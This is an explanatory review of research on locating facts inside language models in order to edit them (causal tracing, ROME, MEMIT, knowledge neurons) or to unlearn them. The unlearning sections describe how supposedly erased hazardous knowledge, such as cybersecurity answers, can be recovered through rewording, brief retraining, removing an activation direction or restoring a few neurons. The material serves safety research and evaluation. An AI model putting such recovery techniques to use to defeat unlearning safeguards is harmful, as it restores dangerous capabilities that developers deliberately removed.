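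## Locating facts in order to rewrite them

Facts go out of date, and a language model keeps giving the old ones until someone changes it. Retraining a large model is expensive, and fine-tuning it on a few corrections can disturb other things it has learned. Researchers therefore wanted a way to change one fact at a time, and the obvious plan was to find where the network stores the fact and then edit it there. This plan makes sense if a network stores each fact at certain weights, and if changing those weights changes the fact with the least damage to everything else. Methods built on this plan are called "locate-then-edit".

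Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out the standard form of locating facts in order to rewrite them in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in the city of", and Seattle. An edit replaces the object. To decide where to edit, they developed causal tracing, which finds the activations that causally affect the model's recall of a fact, and they used the result to choose which weights to change. Much of the later dispute is about this step from activations to weights.

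### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses the same three runs as activation patching, but with random noise instead of a second prompt. In the clean run, the model gets "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher records the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model can no longer identify the landmark. In the third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one token and one layer.

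The more probability returns to "Seattle" in the third run, the more that activation matters. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express this as a fraction of what the noise removed:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

For the Space Needle prompt, they report a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with the subject noised. If restoring one activation raised the probability to, say, 0.40, the effect would be (0.40 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.43.

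Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of them. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only up to 1.6. They then repeated the restorations with the MLPs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The MLPs between those layers therefore seem essential to processing the subject's name.

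"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the middle MLPs respond to the subject by adding stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, causal tracing can point to a region of the network, but there is no single right layer for a given fact.

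### ROME

Meng and colleagues tested this by writing new facts into one MLP using Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a key-value memory. The neuron values at the last token of the subject are the key k, and the matrix returns the value Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes W so that it returns a different value for the Space Needle's key and nearly the same values as before for all other keys.

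The first step is to find the key. ROME runs the model on the subject's name after various snippets of random text and averages the neuron values, which gives k\*. Next it finds the value. Gradient descent searches for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, with a penalty if the model also changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". The last step changes the matrix:

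W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes which keys the layer usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so the change has rank one. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the result is the old value plus Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k\* is (1, 0) and another subject's key is (0.1, 1), that subject's value shifts by a tenth of the change made for the Space Needle. Edits therefore tend to change the values of subjects with similar keys too.

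To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". In the table of results for GPT-2 XL, the first two columns show how often the false answer was more likely than the true one after the edit. The last column shows how often the true answer stayed more likely for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

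| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on the size of the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. But the fine-tuning baselines also changed just one layer, so the table mostly compares ways of changing a layer and provides little evidence about whether ROME's layer was the right one. To test that, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and carried over to paraphrases best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. The researchers took the rough match between these results and tracing as evidence that they understood both where the model stores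 facts and how.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. They traced facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and chose layers 3 to 8, where freezing the MLPs made a large difference. MEMIT works out what the stream should contain after layer 8 for each new fact, then spreads the change over the six layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that each contributes about the same amount. In each layer, the change to the matrix is

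Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the differences between the values they should return and the values they return now, and C₀ stands for the memories to be preserved. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to 96.7 per cent of the edited prompts and 89.7 per cent of paraphrases. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 69.6 and 64.8 per cent. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached 21.0 per cent and cut accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0 to 0.9 per cent.

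### Whether tracing finds the right layer

Both methods use tracing results averaged over many facts. Tracing and editing results can agree on average even if tracing is useless for any particular fact, so Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already got right. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them by editing layer 6, its default for this model.

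They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible gain in probability the new answer made:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were very slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13), although they should be easier to edit if the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and measured how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predicted rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948.

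The figure of 0.947 makes the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the 0.947 must therefore come from ROME's failure at the last layer, so it gives little guidance on choosing among the others. Scores this close to the maximum also vary too little for tracing to predict much, but tracing added little on measures that varied more, too. For ROME's success on paraphrases, the choice of layer gave an R² of 0.279 and tracing added 0.024. For a form of fine-tuning that changed one layer, the figures on the edited prompt were 0.756 and 0.002. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only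 0.002.

Perhaps tracing and editing pose different problems. Tracing recovers a true answer from a noisy prompt, while editing makes the model give a false answer to a clean one. To test this, Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit, each closer to tracing in some way. The closest was Fact Forcing, which changes the weights so that the model gives the true answer even when the subject is noised. The link between tracing and editing partly returned with this edit. Adding tracing raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666 when they fine-tuned five layers, and from 0.697 to 0.724 when they fine-tuned one. The effect was statistically significant but small, and Fact Forcing has no obvious practical use. Tracing added at most 0.011 to R² for edits that strengthened a true fact, and at most 0.003 for edits that erased one.

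Hase and colleagues suggest that editing layer 6 works because information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others add. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. Meng and colleagues, however, cite a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues on reordering transformer layers as evidence that the order of layers matters little. Hase and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that it matters a great deal, which is why they find their own explanation surprising.

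Their result is consistent with part of the first premise. They credit tracing with showing that MLPs and the subject's last token matter, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. Tracing thus helped researchers choose the kind of component and the token, but not the layer for a particular fact. Wang and Veitch later found a similar result for truthfulness, where edits at random attention heads worked as well as edits at the located ones. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

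### The dispute over knowledge neurons

If whole layers are too coarse, the fact might still have a precise location in a few neurons. Dai and colleagues proposed this in 2022, after studying BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They scored each neuron by scaling its activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and adding up how strongly the probability P of the right answer responded along the way:

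score = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(γw̄)/∂w dγ

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found that a fact typically depended on two to five neurons, mostly in the top layers, and called these knowledge neurons. Setting them to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other tokens. But editing facts through such neurons in GPT-2 XL changed few answers, as the table above shows.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those", so the method located grammar as precisely as it locates facts. Switching these neurons off shifted probabilities but seldom changed which word the model rated more likely. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of which tokens go together, and that these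 patterns don't amount to knowledge. Finding grammar this way doesn't refute the thesis, because a network could keep both facts and grammar in a few neurons each. The weak effect on answers is more damaging, because the original evidence for the thesis was that changing the neurons changes the model's answers.

A fact's location should also stay the same when someone rewords the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization*. They found the neurons for several wordings of each fact and calculated what share of them appeared for more than one wording. If three wordings pick out neurons A and B, B and C, and D and E, only B of the five neurons appears more than once, so the score is 0.2. In Llama 3 8B, all three methods they tried classed the same 77 per cent of facts as inconsistent, and these facts had an average score of about 0.03. The percentage depends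 on the threshold used, but even the "consistent" facts averaged under 0.2.

To test whether the inconsistent scores were just noise in the methods, Chen and colleagues erased the neurons they had found for one wording of a question, then asked it in other words. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, the effect of the erasure on other wordings scored only 0.04, compared with 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are associated with a query rather than a fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. An editing method built on this idea did 8 to 9 per cent better than two baselines at erasing facts.

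Causal tracing results also depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, traced the fact of the Space Needle's location to layer 18 with one prompt and to layer 14 with another. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These are single examples, but anyone using a method that edits one layer has to choose which of these layers to edit.

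The answer also depends on which part of the prompt gets the noise. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, added it to the relation ("is in the city of") instead of the subject. Tracing then pointed to higher MLPs and to attention layers from the middle upwards. When they used ROME on GPT-J to change facts through the subject, 91 per cent of the edits also held when tested through the relation, but only 31 per cent of the edits made through the relation held when tested through the subject. The second premise holds only if there is a definite set of weights to change, and for many facts these methods give several sets.

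### Edits that leave the old fact behind

A model that has really learned that the Space Needle is in Paris should also answer related questions as if that were true. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit. Niu and colleagues found that ROME also fails with synonyms, so an edit about what treats a toothache may not apply to tooth pain.

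Edits also often fail to update the facts that follow from the edited one. If an edit moves the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer to which city he studied in should change from Dublin to Boston. Niu and colleagues report that Yao and colleagues tested such cases and found success rates of about 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for simple paraphrases. Changing one key in one matrix doesn't automatically update the many facts logically connected to the edited one.

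An edited model can also return to its old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, a model edited to say that Donald Trump is president answers correctly, but says Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the prompt. They tested three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer. The second column gives accuracy on unrelated facts in the test with summaries.

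| Method | Unrelated facts | After a summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52 | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| ROME | 85 | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 86 | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 89 | 73 | 68 | 35 |

AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect a model's other knowledge, does that best here, but models edited with it also return to the old answer most often after the first two prefixes. Fine-tuned models do so least often, but fine-tuning badly damages their knowledge of unrelated facts. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases already known to be prone to it.

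Xie and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the edited models. The old answer came back in the later layers, at the last token of the prompt. MLPs there made it less likely, but certain attention heads made it much more likely. They conclude that these heads hold some of the original knowledge. That would fit accounts in which factual recall happens in several stages, and would explain why changing the middle MLPs is not enough. But all three prefixes mention the old answer, so heads that only copy names from the prompt could produce much the same pattern.

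Damage also builds up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME and MEMIT. The model slowly lost earlier edits and other facts, and then its performance collapsed. The collapse came much later with MEMIT than with ROME. The paper conjectures that facts are spread over several layers, so forcing each change into a single layer makes the model unstable.

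### How editing methods choose their layers now

Despite all this, researchers still use locate-then-edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) calls it a mainstream approach to editing and describes causal tracing as the widely adopted method for the locating step. But most current methods no longer use tracing to find individual facts. Instead, researchers trace a sample of facts once for each model, then make every edit in the same layer or group of layers. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes tracing as a step that identifies the layer to edit or "motivates a fixed choice" of one.

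*Moir* (2026) does this for six models and edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In one of the models, Qwen3, the effect peaked at layer 8 before the developers trained it to follow instructions and at layer 14 afterwards, so the default layers for one version may not suit the next. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, then tests eight candidate groups of layers by making 1,000 edits with each.

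Such tests are worthwhile because a model's tracing results may not match the layers that are best to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that write by filling in blanks across a whole text instead of adding one token at a time. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream it was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing found little effect. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method doesn't explain the mismatch. The researchers chose where to edit by measuring editing success directly.

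Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, estimated how much locating each fact separately could improve editing. They edited facts at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact, chosen with hindsight, with the best single layer for the whole dataset. For GPT-2 XL on a standard set of questions, the success rates were 1.000 and 0.999. The gap was larger on a set of biographical texts, where Gemma3-12B scored 0.930 with the best layer for each fact and 0.854 with a single layer. In most cases, though, even a perfect method of locating individual facts would improve these edits very little.

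The choice of layer still matters. Datta and colleagues choose it by comparing gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make an answer more likely. For each layer, they multiply the gradient for the old answer by the gradient for the new one, add up the results over a sample of facts, and pick the layer with the highest total. Compared with choosing layers at random, the gradient method raised an overall score from 0.635 to 0.711 in GPT-2 XL, from 0.831 to 0.862 in Llama 2 and from 0.709 to 0.782 in Gemma3. Tracing also did better than random choice, and the gradient method beat tracing by about 2 per cent on average in GPT-2 XL. The two methods differed more in speed. The gradient method was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while tracing sometimes took as long as trying every layer, which removes the practical reason for using it.

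Some researchers still argue for locating facts more precisely. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which edits models that handle images as well as text, trains a module to choose which layers to edit for each input. Compared with editing layers chosen by tracing, this raised the success rate of edits from 95.2 to 96.0 per cent but lowered the rate on rephrased inputs from 93.3 to 91.1 per cent. Always editing the last three layers scored 94.8 and 93.1 per cent, so all three options were close on these measures.

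Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble*, returned to locating facts in neurons. They scored parameters in every layer much as Dai and colleagues had, then trained only the top-scoring ones, about 1 per cent of the model. On one set of false facts, their edits to Llama 2 succeeded 99 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for both ROME and MEMIT. They didn't compare this with training a random 1 per cent of the parameters, so the gain may come from the training rather than the choice of parameters. They also found that edits could succeed in many layers and in both MLPs and attention. AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that doesn't locate the fact first, succeeded only 72 per cent of the time on the same facts, but it scored 55 per cent on questions about an edit's consequences, compared with 54 per cent for their method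 and 39 per cent for ROME.

Newer architectures may offer a more natural unit for locating facts. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, consider existing ways of locating knowledge unreliable and propose another. They ask a model the same question in many languages and look for experts that it uses more when it answers correctly than when it answers wrongly. Switching off about 20 of some 6,000 experts made the model fail on over 40 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly, though it still got more than half of them right. This is evidence that the experts play a causal role in recalling the facts, but the researchers did not try to rewrite any facts.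 The method also works only for facts that a model recalls correctly in some languages and not in others, which the researchers expect to be the ones stored least redundantly.

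## Locating knowledge in order to remove it

Removing knowledge is a harder test than editing it. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris succeeds if the model answers "Paris". The old fact may survive elsewhere in the network, but for many purposes that matters little. It matters much more when a developer wants a model to lose someone's phone number or the details of a hacking technique. Even if the model stops giving the answer, someone with a cleverer prompt, or with access to the weights and a little training data, may get it back.

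Researchers call this task unlearning. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) define it as efficiently removing the influence of chosen training data from a model after training. Ideally, the resulting model should match one that never saw the data. The surest way to achieve this is to delete the data and train again, but that takes too much computation for a large model. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser standard common for language models. The model's answers to one set of questions, the forget set, should change substantially, even when someone rewords the questions, while its answers to another, the retain set, should stay much the same. A model can meet this standard by suppressing knowledge it still has.

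### Checking whether knowledge remains

The easiest way to check whether a model has forgotten something is to ask about it differently. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a post from Microsoft Research, describes how standard tests suggested successful forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests. Researchers can also look inside the model with probes, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers instead of reading what it writes.

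Relearning is a more demanding check. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a version from earlier work by Deeb and Roger, which splits the forget set in two, retrains the model on the right answers to one half, and tests it on the other. If the facts are unrelated, the first half contains no information about the second, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the model already. The test is unreliable when the facts are related. If the forget set consists of basketball players, a model that relearns the sport for half of them can reasonably answer "basketball" for the rest.

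If one of these checks recovers an answer that guessing can't explain, the knowledge was still in the network. Another check might still succeed after one fails.

### Editing the lookup stage

The argument for locating knowledge before removing it assumes that models recall facts in two stages, much as Meng and colleagues proposed. MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream (lookup), and later components extract the answer from it (extraction). An edit to the extraction stage blocks one route to the answer but leaves the information in the stream, where another prompt or some retraining can reach it. An edit to the lookup stage should last longer because it keeps the information out of the stream.

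Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Most of their experiments replaced facts with false ones, so they tested removal by checking whether the true answer came back. One dataset links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport after each layer, and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose fastest. Facts from CounterFact have too many possible answers for such probes, so they first found the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

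The researchers compared these lookup locations with ones chosen by output tracing, their name for methods such as causal tracing that measure only effects on the final answer. For other baselines, they updated the whole model, all the MLPs or a random selection of components. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of parameters. In every case they fine-tuned the chosen parameters towards the new answers, and also trained on other facts and ordinary text to limit the damage.

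The clearest results came from editing models to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40 per cent. After retraining on half of the athletes, models with edits chosen by output tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of the lost information about the other half, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited at the lookup stage. Edits chosen by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, which is consistent with the doubts Hase and colleagues raised about causal tracing.

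Only this one task supports the relearning result. When the researchers changed all the players of one sport, relearning was too easy, for the reason given above. On CounterFact, hardly any of the knowledge came back, wherever the edit was made. Some of the recovered answers may also be lucky guesses, since there were only three sports to choose from.

Probe results agreed with the relearning test. After output-tracing edits, a probe could still read the original sport from early layers, with a peak accuracy of nearly 100 per cent, and it was least accurate after lookup edits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an edit can't affect activations in the layers before it, so an edit confined to later layers leaves the early ones readable. The researchers had also chosen the lookup layers for sports by where probes began to succeed.

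### Unlearning at the wrong weights

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the choice of parameters matters for unlearning. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of them. They chose among value vectors, the rows of an MLP's second matrix. Each neuron multiplies its value vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

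Running an unlearning method for longer usually makes the model forget more, but also damages more of what it should keep, so a comparison of two methods at an arbitrary stopping point can favour either. Lee and colleagues instead measured forgetting and retention throughout the process, plotted one against the other, and took the area under the curve, where a perfect score is 1. They measured memory by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest.

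They first used each of three existing methods to select the 10 per cent of value vectors most relevant to the forget set, and compared these selections with a random 10 per cent. In OLMo the random vectors clearly did better, scoring 0.582 against 0.508 to 0.542 for the methods. In Llama they scored 0.529 against 0.491 to 0.525, nearly tying with the best method.

Perhaps the methods had just picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones:

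1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set only, updating all of its parameters.
2. Choose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random, and train the model on the forget set while updating only those. Everything it learns in this step is now in the chosen vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget set by updating either those vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning methods. WGA makes the unwanted answers less likely, NPO and DPO treat them as negative examples in preference training, and RMU scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted material. The table gives the average area under the curve.

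| Method | Llama, true vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, true vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the true location made no detectable difference (every p-value was above 0.3). A test with five seeds could miss a small advantage, but no two averages differed by more than 0.007. Lee and colleagues then trained the vectors to make each MLP's output match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Training the wrong vectors matched those outputs about as well as training the right ones.

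The true location would be decisive in this experiment if unlearning methods had the old values of the chosen vectors. The models before and after step 2 differ only in those vectors, so restoring their old values would remove the knowledge perfectly. Without the old values, unlearning methods have to find new ones by training, and training can find a solution in many places.

### How both results can be right

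Guo and colleagues compared stages of recall, while Lee and colleagues compared two sets of vectors scattered randomly across the whole model. Neither set is concentrated in the lookup stage, so their experiment can't show whether that stage is special.

The two studies also measured different things. Lee and colleagues' main scores measure the model's outputs, and the same output can have different internal causes. Suppose one value vector raises the score of an unwanted answer by 3. Unlearning could shrink that contribution to 0, or change another vector so that it contributes −3. The answer's score is the same either way. But in the second case the original vector still contributes 3, so the answer may return if retraining weakens the other vector, or if a reworded question activates only the original. Matching the MLP outputs layer by layer doesn't rule out the second case, because both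 vectors can belong to the same MLP.

Boglioni and colleagues ran a relearning test on knowledge whose location they already knew. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. When training on a group's details, they let only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights change. They then used three of the groups for the forget set and the other three for the retain set.

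Each unlearning method's score is the probability that a weight from the true set looked more altered than a weight from outside it, so chance is 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a strong method that doesn't locate anything first, scored 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which locate first, did no better. A fourth method, given the true weights and a simple training objective, scored 0.915.

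To test relearning, Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on details of other invented people, then tried 200 times to extract each forgotten profile. For email addresses, the models edited at the true weights leaked the fewest profiles, while those edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked many. This supports the idea that the location of an edit affects how durable the forgetting is, even when it makes little difference to ordinary scores.

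The evidence that location helps is limited. SimNPO altered the true weights barely more than any others, yet it resisted relearning fairly well, and for phone numbers and driver's licences it did as well as the method given the true weights. After MemFlex was applied, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. The methods also differ in their training objectives, and none applies the simple objective to the wrong weights, a test that would show how much of the benefit comes from location.

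Both studies can be right, because the choice of weights may matter little for making a model stop answering but more for keeping the answer from coming back. Guo and colleagues found a useful place to edit without knowing which weights actually store the knowledge, but their evidence that the edit lasts comes from facts about a few dozen athletes.

### What unlearned models still know

In models trained in the ordinary way, nobody knows which weights hold a piece of knowledge, but researchers can still locate what unlearning changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They did the work in a fellowship programme of Anthropic,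 which develops the AI model Claude.

The test was WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. When asked to choose A, B, C or D, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked highest for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

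That comparison did not require locating the knowledge. Examining the neurons helped explain how a model could store an answer but fail to give it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after unlearning, and looked at which words its value vector made more likely. They found two main patterns.

The methods that looked most successful on the standard test had trained the model to react to cybersecurity text as if to a trigger. Such text sets off a disturbance that spreads through the activations and disrupts the calculation. Two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations in one direction whenever the question was about cybersecurity. Removing that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

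With other methods, including NPO and SimNPO, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers, but the last layers suppressed it. Neurons that are active on nearly all text had become 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with a method called TAR. In several models, returning a few dozen of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

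Returning neurons to an earlier state puts back a little of the original model, which might restore some knowledge, but a few dozen neurons are unlikely to account for many unrelated answers. Removing a direction is clearer evidence because it doesn't restore any of the old weights. It also suggests that the nine models that did badly on the probability comparison had not necessarily lost their knowledge. If the 32 to 47 per cent refers to the same questions, the K-FADE and CUT models were among those nine.

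There was a similar finding in 2024, when *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reported that RMU works mostly by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the topic is hazardous. Removing the junk restored a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge. In the same year, Deeb and Roger's relearning test restored accuracy on held-out facts to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

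Hiding knowledge is easy to detect, but removing it by deleting neurons is difficult, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) show in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, making a model get the fact wrong took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. Neurons also serve several facts. One in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking could therefore affect what the model says about the Bible.

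### Deciding the location during training

Developers who control the training can avoid the search by deciding in advance where a model will learn something. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the basic method. In ordinary training, the gradient from each piece of text can change every weight. Gradient routing first multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest version of training, the update to a weight w is

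w ← w − η · m(x) · g(x)

where x is the text, g the gradient for that weight, η the size of the step, and m the mask. The mask is usually 1 for weights that may learn from the text and 0 for weights that may not. It affects only learning, so the model can still use all of its weights to make predictions. After training, the developer deletes the weights reserved for the unwanted topic.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version called GRAM, which researchers at AE Studio developed with the company. Dual-use knowledge, such as virology, can serve good or bad ends. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use topic. The model trains on general text in the usual way. When it trains on a virology text, the general weights freeze and only the virology module learns. The developer can switch each module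 on or off, so one training run with four topics yields 16 (2⁴) versions of the model.

The researchers tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic, then on a mix of web text, code and scientific papers. The four dual-use topics in the second test were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data. An attacker who retrained the model on a small amount of harmful data found the knowledge about as hard to recover as after filtering, but could easily restore knowledge that an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

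GRAM matched filtering, the baseline that doesn't use location, at removing knowledge. Unlike filtering, it lets the developer keep the knowledge for trusted users without paying for a second training run. That is a practical reason to choose where the knowledge is stored, though it doesn't help with models that already exist.

The measured loss of general ability is small. Anthropic reports that deleting modules did not degrade general performance, but its tests measured how well the model predicts text, not how well it does practical tasks. Nobody has tried GRAM at the scale of the largest models. Boglioni and colleagues, who used masks of this kind to plant knowledge of their invented people, did run ordinary benchmarks, and on most of them their models scored slightly above or below the originals. The largest difference was 4 per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter model on a set of easy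 science questions, and the difference went the other way on a harder set.

All of these methods need labels identifying each text's topic, and labels for billions of documents will contain mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), with biology as the topic to remove. It compares SGTM with weak filtering, which drops only articles labelled as biology, and strict filtering, which also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given level of performance on other topics, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did.

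The study suggests why labelling mistakes do less harm than expected. Unlabelled biology texts mostly changed the weights reserved for biology, even though nothing in the training forced them to. Once those weights begin to specialise, further learning on the same subject seems to concentrate in them. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's summary of this research, restoring the removed knowledge took seven times more retraining than after traditional unlearning.

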